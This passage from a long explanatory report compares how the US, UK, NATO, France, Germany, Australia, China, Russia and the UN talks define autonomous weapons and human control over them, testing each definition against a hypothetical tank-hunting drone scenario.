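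The ministry later dropped the wording about intent from its stated position on weapons. UNA-UK, the British association that supports the United Nations, welcomed the change because the old wording had directed attention to futuristic machines. But the ministry did not adopt another definition of an autonomous weapon, and a second Lords committee, on AI in weapon systems, reported in December 2023 that Britain had none. According to the committee's summary, the UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), the ministry said that such terms "have acquired a meaning beyond their literal interpretation" and that a narrow definition could soon be out of date.

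In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, Professor Christian Enemark told the committee that a broad definition, such as the International Committee of the Red Cross's, covers some weapons that already exist. The old British definition, he said, seemed to cover only systems controlled by a highly sophisticated future AI.

The committee proposed defining a "fully" autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, "can identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force" without needing further input from an operator. A "partially" autonomous system would have varying degrees of decision-making autonomy in critical functions such as identification and engagement.

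The first of these resembles the American definition, but it would give a different result for the tank example. The Pentagon can treat the drones as semi-autonomous at launch because the unit intends them to attack only one formation. The Lords' wording depends on what a system "can" do and contains no exception for intended use. If the drones' software can find and attack tanks by itself, they are fully autonomous from launch, before any tank has moved.

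In the Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), the government rejected the proposal and refused to adopt any "official or operative definition". It feared that campaigners would use such a definition as the starting point for a treaty banning whatever it covered, and that less scrupulous adversaries would ignore the ban. It also objected that the proposed wording focused on a system's potential and disregarded the controls around it. The wording could cover even a weapon that its owners had prevented from ever acting autonomously.

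The fear of a ban is the weaker reason, since a government can define a term while opposing a treaty, and the United States has defined autonomous weapons since 2012 without banning any. The objection about potential is stronger, because a test based only on capability would treat a drone with its autonomous mode locked the same as one with that mode switched on. The American directive deals with that problem by referring to intended modes, so the ministry could have amended the committee's wording in the same way.

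In the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024), Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary who sat on the committee, said that making policy without a definition was like tailoring a suit for a man "whose measurements are shrouded in secrecy". He also recalled a warning from Professor Taddeo, one of the committee's witnesses, that loose definitions let unscrupulous states develop autonomous weapons without calling them that.

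### What British documents use now

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), an internal rulebook better known as JSP 936, gives a working description of an autonomous system that applies only for the purposes of that document. The ministry published it nine months after refusing to define an autonomous weapon.

Much of the text comes from the 2017 definition, but an autonomous system no longer has to understand intent. It must be capable of "acting on high-level goal-setting provided by human operators", perceive its surroundings, and choose a course of action from several alternatives without depending on human oversight. An automated system can also run with little human involvement but performs only pre-programmed actions. The ministry adds that some autonomous systems may use machine learning to change their own actions.

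Existing weapons can meet this test, and whether the tank drones do depends on their software. Consider two versions of them:

- The first version flies a fixed search pattern over the 25 square kilometres and dives on the first object that matches a stored image of a tank. It performs only pre-programmed actions, so it is automated under JSP 936. Under the American directive it is autonomous, because no operator selected the tank it hits.
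- The second version plans its own route around air defences and shares out the work with the other drones, but it attacks only vehicles that an operator marked before launch and that it has tracked ever since. Under JSP 936 it is autonomous, because it pursues a goal by choosing among alternatives. Under the American directive it is semi-autonomous.

The two countries' labels are reversed. The British distinction makes sense because commanders can more easily foresee what a machine will do if it follows fixed rules. But even though the first drone's rule is perfectly predictable, nobody can predict which vehicle it will destroy without knowing what is in the area. The American question of who chose the target is usually more informative for the law on distinguishing military targets from civilian objects.

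Misclassifying a system has smaller consequences for a British project team than for an American one, because the American classification can trigger senior review. The Ministry of Defence applies JSP 936 to AI at every level of autonomy, from manual operation upwards, and tells teams to account for the reduced scope for human decisions at higher levels. It publishes no list of acceptable and unacceptable systems because it holds that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in every category.

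JSP 936 covers software that counts as AI, so a weapon that searches for targets using conventional code could fall outside it. The American directive would still apply to an equivalent American weapon. In oral evidence published by the UK Parliament, Enemark observed that the government seemed to prefer a policy on "AI-enabled weapons systems" to one on autonomous weapons, and JSP 936 fits that preference.

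Ministers also continue to use the term "fully autonomous weapon systems", which none of these documents defines. In an undated parliamentary answer, the Ministry of Defence repeated that Britain has no such systems and does not intend to develop them, then described the safeguards it would apply "when deploying autonomous weapon systems". The assurance therefore covers only systems that count as "fully" autonomous. Asked about such weapons in the House of Commons in June 2025, the armed forces minister, Luke Pollard, relied on compliance with humanitarian law, which applies to weapons in any category.

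The ministry committed to reviewing JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review of the November 2024 version was due by November 2026. Anyone classifying a British system should check for a later edition.

### NATO's vocabulary

NATO has agreed on terms for autonomy but not on a category of autonomous weapons. The alliance's terminology database describes an autonomous system as one that decides and acts to reach desired goals within defined parameters, using knowledge it has acquired and its awareness of a changing situation. Its course of action may be the best available but may also be unpredictable.

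Peers understood in 2024 that the British government relied on this definition. Lord Browne complained in the House of Lords that it left "desired", "goals", "unpredictable" and "parameters" undefined. The tank example shows why "parameters" matters most. If the commander set only a type of target, the drones may follow tanks anywhere, but if the parameters include the original location, drones that spread over 25 square kilometres have exceeded them. The definition leaves open how tight the limits must be and whether a system that breaks them is still autonomous or is faulty.

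The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 reproduces a different definition, from NATO, under which a system has autonomy if it can deal with uncertainty by "independently composing and selecting among different courses of action". Autonomy in this sense requires a contextual understanding of the world and comes in levels, from fully manual to fully autonomous. The drones probably have some autonomy once the formation scatters, because they then face uncertainty and must choose where to look. But a drone that only compares images with a template has little contextual understanding, so its level of autonomy would be low.

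Other bodies around the alliance have used the term in incompatible ways. *Platform Autonomy*, an article from the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), which supports NATO's air forces with research, treats autonomy as a matter of degree. It defines an unmanned platform as autonomous to the extent that it can complete a pre-defined mission with or without further human interaction. A JAPCC flyer takes something close to the British view of 2017, contending that people wrongly call today's complex systems autonomous and should call them fully automated. The tank drones would be autonomous according to the article and automated according to the flyer, and neither document is NATO policy.

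The MCDC, a multinational military research programme, offered a more practical approach in its policy guidance of 2013-14. It applied the term "autonomy" to particular functions as well as whole systems, and measured autonomy by how much human oversight each function or system needs. An analyst can then describe the drones' navigation and their choice of targets separately.

NATO's AI strategy does not resolve the disagreement, because it sets no common test for what counts as an autonomous weapon. Each ally still classifies its own weapons, reviews their legality and decides whether to field them. NATO likewise presents its aims for autonomous systems as ones that "NATO and Allies" will pursue responsibly under their values and international law. In a joint operation, American and British units could classify identical drones differently, and the alliance's staff would have no agreed classification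 to impose.

### France, Germany and Australia

France distinguishes between weapons it rejects and weapons it is willing to use. In 2019 Florence Parly, then the armed forces minister, said France would not entrust life-and-death decisions to a machine that acted fully autonomously and was beyond human control. The Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the minister, defined the two categories in an April 2021 opinion.

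The committee defined a fully autonomous lethal weapon as one that can change its own operating rules, particularly those for engaging targets, beyond the framework people have set for its use. Such a weapon can also decide to act without a human commander having assessed the situation. The committee opposed these weapons. It defined a partially autonomous lethal weapon as one that carries out tasks a commander has given it, which can include identifying and engaging targets. The commander must first assess the situation, take responsibility, and limit when, where and under what other conditions the weapon operates.

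A weapon can therefore select its own targets and still be acceptable to France. Drones instructed to attack one model of tank inside the 5 km by 5 km area would be autonomous under the American directive but only partially autonomous under the French definitions, because they stay within rules set by a commander. They would move towards the category France forbids if they attacked lorries after failing to find tanks, or extended the search area themselves.

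Once the formation scatters, the commander's assessment is out of date, because it covered one group of tanks in one place. The French definitions do not specify how long an assessment remains valid. If the commander foresaw that the tanks might disperse and judged the whole area suitable for an attack, the drones are still partially autonomous. Without that judgment, their use no longer meets the conditions for the permitted category, although the drones are not fully autonomous either, since they have not rewritten any rules.

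Germany once defined autonomy even more narrowly than Britain. At the UN talks in April 2018, its delegation treated the ability to learn and develop self-awareness as essential to autonomy. No drone in the tank example comes close to meeting that standard. Germany has since moved towards the French position. In 2022 it joined France and several other European states in proposing to outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate other weapons with autonomous features. The 2018 statement is therefore poor evidence of how Germany would classify a weapon today.

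Australia's policy of March 2026 sets requirements for using AI rather than classifying weapons. According to The Cove, uses of AI must be lawful, follow values-based principles and have proportionate controls. An Australian officer could check whether the use of the drones meets these requirements without deciding if the drones are autonomous. The Cove also notes that Australia has co-sponsored UN papers with Britain and the United States. Australia's approach is therefore likely to resemble theirs, but those two countries classify the drones differently, so the resemblance does not show how Australia would classify them.

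### Numbered scales of autonomy

For a long time, engineers tried to avoid arguing over a single dividing line by grading autonomy in levels. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying the remote control of undersea vehicles, published a scale of ten levels. At the lowest level, a person does the whole job. At the middle levels, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves, or tells the person in time to stop it. At the highest level, the computer decides and acts on its own.

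In July 2003, a group of US government specialists and contractors began work on Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS). They wanted to define levels of autonomy that could be measured, and Huang (2004) edited their first set of terms. The group's later framework combined a machine's independence from people with the difficulty of its mission and environment, so a vehicle that crosses a battlefield alone scores higher than one that crosses an empty car park alone.

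In July 2012 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, recommended abandoning the debate over levels of autonomy. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, argued that the scales focused attention on the computer rather than on how people and machines would work together. A single level also suggests that a machine's autonomy is fixed, although the division of work can differ between functions and change during a mission. The board wanted designers to decide which tasks to give to people and which to machines at each stage of a mission and each level of command. Caton, in a paper for the US Army War College, similarly advised doctrine writers to treat autonomy as a varying function rather than a discrete property of a system.

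The UK returned to a numbered scale in its Defence AI Strategy of June 2022, which contains a five-step spectrum of autonomy. The UK Parliament reproduced the spectrum in its summary of the Lords report. Step 1 is human operation and step 2 is operator assistance. At step 3, task autonomy, the system carries out pre-set tasks that an operator has started. At step 4, conditional autonomy, the system carries out an action selected by the operator, under supervision and in specified conditions. At step 5, the system is highly autonomous and makes independent decisions within goals that people have set.

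The tank example supports the board's objection. At launch, the drones are at step 3 if they have only a pre-set task, or step 4 if someone is supervising them. Once the link fails, nobody is supervising them, so step 4 no longer applies. If they then plan their own search for the scattered tanks, they are at step 5, and if they break off as programmed, they are at step 3. Their hardware and software stay the same throughout. A single number for the whole weapon also hides the difference between steering independently, which few people object to, and choosing a target independently, which is the main point of dispute.

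The table compares the results for the tank example, with the American directive included as a reference point.

| Document | Test applied | Verdict on the tank example |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Whether an operator selected the targets, and how the users intend the weapon to work | Semi-autonomous at launch; autonomous if designed to keep searching after the tanks scatter |
| UK Joint Doctrine Publication 0-30.2 (2017, withdrawn) | Whether the system understands higher-level intent | Not autonomous at any point |
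| Lords committee's proposal (2023, rejected) | Whether the system can identify, select and engage targets by itself | Fully autonomous from launch if the software has that ability |
| UK JSP 936 (2024) | Whether the system pursues goals by choosing among actions, or only performs pre-programmed ones | Autonomous if the drones plan their own search; automated if they follow a fixed pattern |
| UK Defence AI Strategy (2022) | Position on a five-step spectrum | Step 3 or 4 at launch; step 5 if the drones plan their own search without a link |
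| NATO terminology | Whether the system decides and acts towards goals within defined parameters | Probably autonomous while searching; no separate verdict on the drones as weapons |
| French Defence Ethics Committee (2021) | Whether the weapon can change its own rules and act without a commander's assessment | Partially autonomous; acceptable after scattering only if the commander's assessment covered the wider area |
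| German statement at the UN (2018) | Whether the system can learn and develop self-awareness | Not autonomous |
| Australian AI policy (2026) | Lawfulness, values-based principles and proportionate controls | No category assigned; the requirements apply either way |

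## Classifying it under Chinese, Russian and United Nations texts

Most of the allied definitions cover at least some weapons that armed forces already own. In United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, China and Russia have argued for definitions that exclude almost all existing weapons. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Whatever definition the talks produce will determine which weapons a future protocol could restrict, so every government has a reason to keep its own weapons outside it.

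### China's five conditions

In a paper submitted to the talks in April 2018, China listed five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon. *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018) quotes them. The table applies the five characteristics to the drones in the tank example after the radio link has failed, and to an ordinary anti-personnel mine.

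| Condition | What it requires | Tank drones without a link | Anti-personnel mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | A large enough charge to kill | Met | Met |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the whole task | Met only if the task starts after launch | Met once someone has laid it |
| Impossibility of termination | No way to stop the device once it has started | Met only if the drones have no timer or abort rule | Usually met |
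| Indiscriminate effect | Killing and maiming "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets" | Not met, because they look for tanks | Met |
| Evolution | Learning from its surroundings in a way that exceeds human expectations | Not met, if the software stops learning before launch | Not met |

The drones fail at least two of the conditions. They would fail the fourth even if they attacked the wrong tanks, because a weapon that looks for tanks does not kill regardless of target. The mine meets four conditions and fails only the one that requires an ability to learn.

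China's later *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposes a ban on systems "with all of the five characteristics", so a weapon that lacks any one of them falls outside the definition. As Kania points out, this would exclude a highly autonomous weapon that could tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, or one with a failsafe that shut it down after a malfunction. The Harpy lacks the fourth characteristic because it attacks only signals that match its library of enemy radars. Russia's V2U also lacks it, if it picks out military targets as Ukrainian intelligence describes.

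The fourth condition also makes the definition nearly redundant, because the duty of distinction already prohibits the use of any weapon that meets all five conditions. A ban on such weapons would add an explicit rule about machines that learn and cannot be stopped, but it would not prohibit any attack that is now lawful.

China changed its view of what should follow from the definition twice between December 2016 and April 2018. In December 2016 it supported a binding protocol modelled on the one against blinding lasers. In its April 2018 paper, it dropped that support and referred only to considering how general legal norms apply. Days later, on 13 April, the Chinese delegation announced that it wanted to negotiate a ban, but stressed that the ban would cover only use, so states could continue to develop and produce the weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of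 groups that want a treaty, added China to its list of states in favour of a ban, which then had 26 members.

### Acceptable and unacceptable weapons

China widened the discussion to military AI in general with a position paper in December 2021. According to China Daily, a state-run newspaper, the paper urged countries to be prudent, comply with humanitarian law and keep their weapons under human control. An officer could not use these general principles to classify a particular drone.

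China's 2022 working paper is more useful for classification. It proposes to prohibit unacceptable autonomous weapons and regulate acceptable ones. It describes the unacceptable class using the five characteristics from 2018, slightly reworded. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous but is "always under human control", which means that people can suspend it at any time and that it complies with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

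A weapon can fall outside both classes. Once the radio link has failed, nobody can suspend the tank drones, so they are not acceptable. They are not unacceptable either, because they neither kill indiscriminately nor learn during the flight. The same is true of many other weapons, including any fire-and-forget missile that its crew cannot call back. China describes its list of characteristics as "not limited to" the five, so it could later add one that covers these weapons, or leave them unclassified.

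In the same paper, China asked that the talks cover only weapons with a lethal payload and exclude autonomy that plays no part in the decision to kill, such as a reconnaissance drone's. It also wanted states to distinguish between offensive and defensive weapons, and between those that attack equipment and those that attack people. The tank drones are offensive and attack equipment, although that equipment has people inside. The paper attaches no rules to these labels and leaves each country to choose its own measures for acceptable weapons.

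The 2022 proposal by France, Germany and other European states has the same two-part structure. But Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter by disarmament campaigners who follow the talks, notes that the two sides still disagreed about what to prohibit. To fall under the European ban, a weapon would not have to be indiscriminate or able to learn.

China's more recent statements are less detailed. In its *Working paper* (2025), from November of that year, China calls the CCW the most appropriate forum for the subject and asks for a balance between military needs and humanitarian concerns, but repeats no definition. It asks for the same balance in an arms control white paper from the same month, in a passage that China Daily published. In September 2026 a Chinese delegate told a preparatory meeting that China supported "continuous development of rules for emerging technologies"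 under the convention, according to the transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The 2022 paper is therefore still the best guide to how China would classify weapons, though it is four years old.

### Evidence about the Chinese armed forces

None of this shows what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) tells its own units. The PLA does not publish its operating rules, and China has no public counterpart to Directive 3000.09. Apart from the diplomatic papers, outsiders rely on *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook by Chinese military academics, and on articles in which officers discuss "intelligentized" warfare, the Chinese term for war that depends heavily on AI. The textbook is evidence of what instructors teach, while an article may be one officer's opinion or a message to foreign readers. Since these texts are not orders, outsiders cannot use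 them to establish what a Chinese drone unit may do when it loses its communications link.

The PLA's dictionary of military terms comes closer to an official definition. The 2011 edition, which Kania quotes, describes an "artificial intelligence weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The tank drones easily meet this definition, though they are not lethal autonomous weapons under the one Chinese diplomats use. The diplomatic definition is therefore a poor guide to what the PLA builds or how it thinks about its weapons. The mismatch does not prove bad faith, because the two terms serve different purposes and the dictionary entry predates most modern AI.

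Kania doubted in 2018 that the PLA would release fully autonomous weapons onto the battlefield. Chinese military culture favours centralised control, and commanders hesitate to give even their human subordinates much freedom. The PLA also has to protect the Communist Party's rule, which makes unpredictable software unwelcome. Kania cites a Chinese chatbot that went offline after answering "No" when asked whether it loved the party. The PLA seemed less troubled, however, by having a person only supervise a weapon and step in if needed.

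This is a reasonable inference from how the PLA is organised, but the same culture could lead to the opposite result. A commander who distrusts junior officers might prefer a machine that carries out the plan exactly as written, particularly if the enemy is jamming the radio. Kania acknowledged that the PLA might someday trust AI more than people, and AI has improved a lot since 2018.

Chinese weapons are as difficult to assess as Chinese texts. Manufacturers and the military describe many of them as "autonomous" or "intelligentized". In a later survey of these programmes, however, Kania (2020) found it difficult to evaluate how sophisticated the weapons were.

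### Russia's definition

Russia published its defence ministry's working definitions in a paper it submitted to the April 2018 talks (Russia, 2018). The ministry defines an autonomous weapons system as an unmanned piece of equipment "that is not a munition" and performs military or support tasks by remote control, autonomously, or by a mixture of the two. It defines a semi-autonomous system as robotic military equipment that requires an operator's involvement.

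These definitions give odd results. A drone that a pilot flies by remote control from start to finish counts as an autonomous weapons system. An unarmed supply robot might count too, because a system can qualify by performing only support tasks. The drones in the tank example probably do not count, because they destroy themselves along with the target, which makes them munitions. Once they work without an operator, they are not semi-autonomous either. The ministry also excludes unguided munitions, mines, unexploded ordnance and munitions that a person steers, much as the Pentagon does.

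Russia did not offer the ministry's definitions as the basis for a treaty. It argued instead that lethal autonomous weapons did not exist yet, and that the talks should discuss only future weapons with advanced AI. It wanted the category to exclude existing systems with a high degree of autonomy, as well as all drones. This would exclude the tank drones, whatever their software can do. A rule that exempts existing systems could also keep exempting new ones as armed forces put them into service, although the 2018 paper does not address that.

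Russia argued that highly automated weapons are already selective and comply with humanitarian law. As an example, it compared guided bombs and missiles with unguided ones aimed at the same target. Guidance does reduce the danger to nearby civilians, but a person chooses a guided bomb's target, so the comparison is weak evidence about weapons that select their own targets.

Russia also objected to defining these weapons by whether they identify targets and decide to strike, which is roughly the American approach. It argued that such a definition would cover systems already in service and imply that people should take these functions back from machines, even where machines perform them better. Russia also doubted that anyone could measure whether human control over a weapon was "significant" enough. That is a fair criticism of the word, but states apply other standards that nobody can measure,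 such as proportionality, which commanders must judge before every attack.

Russia opposed sorting weapons into "good" and "bad" according to the preferences of a particular group of states. Four years later, China proposed a similar division, so the two countries' positions differ more than commentary about a shared Chinese and Russian line suggests.

Russia concludes that existing law is enough. It accepts that people must keep control over weapons and that the officer who decides to use one is responsible, but would let each state choose the form of control. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said in September 2026 that this position was unchanged and that Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March that the United States has taken the same position on new binding rules. States that want new rules reply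 that humanitarian law places duties on states and individuals, not on machines, which may leave gaps in accountability.

### The UN talks and their working definition

CCW meetings decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision, as Human Rights Watch has long complained. The rule keeps the main military powers in the talks because none of them can be outvoted. It also means the agreed text seldom goes further than the most reluctant government will accept.

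From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts chaired by the Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, met formally for 30 days to work on a "set of elements of an instrument", a phrase that leaves open whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group worked from a draft that the chair kept revising. The 18 December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention.

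The word "identify" had been in dispute. The American definition mentions only selecting and engaging targets. A definition that also requires the weapon to identify targets by itself might not cover one that selects and engages targets identified by a person or another system. The chair restored the word in December and added a subparagraph to address this concern, according to Reaching Critical Will. He also deleted a passage defining "lethal".

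The definition remained contentious until the last week. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a separate paper of 31 August 2026 with the chair's suggestions for paragraph 25 alone, which contains the definition. The group adopted its final report, document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on the night of 4 September. According to Italy's disarmament delegation (2026), all 128 parties to the convention had agreed on basic elements for defining these weapons.

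A few hours earlier, In den Bosch had explained how the group understood paragraph 25, according to an unofficial United Nations transcript produced by speech-recognition software. He said that the words "is capable of" govern the whole definition, and that neither a weapon's intended purpose nor its primary function matters. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and function but had not adopted them.

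He then turned to the phrase "specific group of targets", which means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as "a particular formation that the personnel identified". A class of targets within which the weapon makes its own choice is not a specific group in this sense, so a weapon that attacks such a class remains within the definition.

This is very close to the tank example. Once the formation has scattered, the drones themselves select which objects in the class "tank" to attack, so the UN definition covers them. It is less certain whether the definition covers them at launch. The unit has picked out a particular formation, which suggests that it does not. But if their software lets them attack any tank they find, they already have the capability that the chair described as decisive. He told delegates to read the sentences together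 and did not discuss a weapon that can attack a whole class but is ordered to attack one group. Under the American directive, the users' intention would settle that case.

No delegation objected to the chair's explanation at that session, but Turkey, whose industry makes the Kargu-2, put its own understanding of the report on record. It regarded the definition as descriptive and without prejudice to later views, and said that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a commentary on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", which is a fair question given Turkey's statement.

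Other governments and groups regretted the concessions made to reach consensus. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Before the final session, the International Committee of the Red Cross had called the draft definition "workable and principled" in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) and urged states not to narrow it. It also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature. Such a rule would let these weapons target tanks but not a civilian bus that soldiers had borrowed. Earlier drafts had contained this limit, but the July 2026 draft did not. Even so, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026)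 judged the adopted report a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

### The decision of November 2026

The convention's parties met again in November for a review conference, which they hold every few years. After 13 years of discussion, they agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons and gave experts two years to draft a text, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). They did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding.

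The United States had proposed working more slowly, over five years, towards a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. Most states favoured a binding agreement, according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The compromise postpones that dispute until the experts' text is due, in late 2028 at the latest. Adopting the text as a protocol will still require consensus, so any one state could block it.

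The UN definition has no legal force, but it is a useful reference point for classifying a weapon now. The United States, China and Russia did not block the September report, so the definition in paragraph 25 is the only one that all three have accepted in any form.

### Two readings of the Chinese definition

The definition that China accepted in September 2026 is much wider than its own, because a weapon can identify, select and engage targets by itself without being indiscriminate, unstoppable or able to learn. The difference is relevant to an old argument about why China chose such a narrow definition in 2018.

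Kania suspected that China's position was cover. A ban only on weapons with all five characteristics could be symbolic, and would implicitly legitimise autonomous weapons that lacked one of them. The Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the same day the delegation called for a ban. Kania also pointed to the PLA's tradition of "legal warfare", the use of law to discredit an opponent, and wondered whether China hoped to pressure the United States, where public opinion carries more weight.

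A large military runs many projects, and an air force press office need not coordinate with diplomats, so the timing of the contest is only suggestive. It is also unclear why China would have needed cover, since no treaty restricted its programmes and it could have blocked one under the consensus rule. China probably gained more in reputation, because campaigners added it to their list of states that support a ban even though it did not have to change any weapon programme.

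The other reading is that China wanted a ban that the major powers could accept. Its 2016 and 2022 papers both cite the protocol on blinding lasers, which bans lasers designed to blind people permanently but not other military lasers. That narrow scope made the protocol easier for armed forces to accept. A wide definition of autonomous weapons would have covered systems that the United States and Russia already owned, and either of them could have vetoed it. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, found much ambiguity in China's approach. According to *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a forum post that quotes them, they considered the threshold extremely high, but the Chinese delegates they interviewed did not think the definition was narrow.

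If that was the aim, the plan was weak. Russia rejected any new law, so a narrower ban did not win it over. The law of war already prohibits indiscriminate attacks, so a ban on using indiscriminate machines would have achieved little except a precedent. The interviews are some evidence that the delegates were sincere, but diplomats can believe in a position that their military finds convenient for other reasons.

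Both motives may have been at work. Either way, the ban would not have covered any weapon China is known to have. China's acceptance of the wider definition in 2026 is only slight evidence against the idea that it needs the narrow one to protect its weapons, because accepting it created no obligations. Its conduct over the next two years will be better evidence. If Chinese negotiators bring back the five conditions once the experts start drafting prohibitions, the case that China wants the narrow definition for protection will be much stronger.

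## Working out how much human judgment is required

An officer who has classified the twelve drones must still work out what people have to decide, and when. Armed forces and diplomats mostly answer with one of four phrases: "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" in the United States, "context-appropriate human involvement" in Britain, "judgment and care" in NATO, and "meaningful human control" among campaigners and many other governments. A drone can satisfy one of these phrases and fall short of another, even though they sound interchangeable.

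### What each phrase demands

Since 2012 a Pentagon directive has required designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. This is mainly a design requirement. Under separate provisions, the services must certify that operators are trained to exercise that judgment, and anyone who authorises or operates a weapon must do so with appropriate care. The judgment concerns the use of force, so an officer who decides to launch has exercised some of it even if nobody can steer the weapon afterwards. Senior officials who review a design look for room for judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes", so decisions planners made days earlier can count. The directive's glossary defines "operator", "failure" and "operating state", but not "appropriate".

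NATO's phrase comes from the United States. In February 2020 the US secretary of defense adopted five ethical principles for AI, which Directive 3000.09 repeats. The first requires personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" while they remain responsible for the AI they develop and use. NATO adopted this wording in its October 2021 AI strategy and added that clear human responsibility must apply. The word "care" is useful because an officer can exercise judgment carelessly. But the NATO principle covers every military use of AI, from scheduling engine repairs to guiding missiles, and doesn't mention targets or force, so allies have to look for a more specific test in their national rules.

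"Involvement" is the loosest of the four nouns, since someone who only watches a screen is involved. The Ministry of Defence tightens it in its June 2022 policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, by opposing weapons that would operate without such involvement, although it counts limits set before launch as one form of involvement. A British delegate explained the underlying idea at the last session of the UN group of experts, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). People make the judgments that the law requires, such as how much civilian harm to expect, and armed forces then carry them out through "measures of control" on the weapon and on how and where they use it. These measures include controls that people operate directly, but also others, such as a timer that would switch off the drones after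 15 minutes.

"Meaningful human control" requires the most human judgment. The campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate in 2013, in a paper that called for such control over individual attacks. Somebody must understand and control each attack, such as one on a particular group of tanks, so a general decision to send drones to the front would not be enough. Article 36's *A36 march GGE briefing note* (2025) says such control requires people to make informed moral and legal assessments and take responsibility for them. It also requires the weapon to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Finally, people must limit the weapon's types of target, how long and how widely it operates, and the scale of the operation, and must prevent changes to the system that are outside human control.

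| Phrase | What people must influence | Consequence if it is missing | Tank drones after the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate levels of human judgment (US) | The use of force | The Pentagon should not approve the weapon | Probably satisfied if they break off; open to dispute if they keep searching |
| Judgment and care (NATO) | The development and use of any military AI | None specified | No definite answer |
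| Context-appropriate human involvement (UK) | The weapon throughout its life | The Ministry of Defence opposes the weapon | Depends on whether the limits set before launch suit scattered tanks |
| Meaningful human control (Article 36 and many states) | Each attack | The weapon, or that use of it, should be illegal | Probably not satisfied if they keep searching |

### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgment"

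The UN drafts did not keep the campaigners' phrase, "meaningful human control". By July 2024 the chair's draft asked for "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement", which is close to the British wording. *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), from the campaign group Article 36, treated the draft's wording as equivalent to meaningful human control. The group also supported a passage that counted a weapon as autonomous if it needed only "nominal human input" after activation. Without such a passage, a manufacturer could add a button for an operator to press before each strike, show the operator nothing useful, and argue that a person was in control.

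In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch was just as flexible about terms. It wanted an explicit ban on weapons that inherently lack human control, and cared less about whether the ban used the campaigners' phrase or the UN's. It objected that the draft directed states to ensure control without making clear that a weapon lacking it would be illegal.

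On 5 September 2025, 42 countries said in a joint statement delivered by Brazil that the draft was a work in progress but a "sufficient basis for negotiations", and that they were ready to begin, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The standard under discussion was by then "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that delegates had argued that same week about what it meant. The 42 countries were therefore willing to negotiate about human control before delegates had agreed what it required.

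Support grew over the following year. Brazil's updated statement had 47 backers at the group's final session, and Automated Decision Research counted 76 states in all that were willing to negotiate from the text. Seventy of these were parties to the convention, a majority of its members, but the convention's decisions require consensus.

According to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), the US delegation refused to accept the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations thought this too weak to protect civilians. Their concern is understandable, because the proportionality rule depends on what a reasonable commander would have concluded, and a commander can act in good faith and still be unreasonable.

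By the last session, in September 2026, the argument had narrowed to word order. The chair proposed replacing "human judgment and control" with "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because the old order could suggest that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. Greece and Canada preferred the old wording but could accept the new one. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news magazine 한겨레21, reports that Portugal and Pakistan were among the states that wanted to keep "human" in front of both nouns. Under the new wording, a government could argue that a machine may exercise control.

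The group kept the new word order. According to the United Nations transcript, just before the group adopted its report, Turkey stated for the record its understanding that "control and human judgment" created no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and did not require constant direct control.

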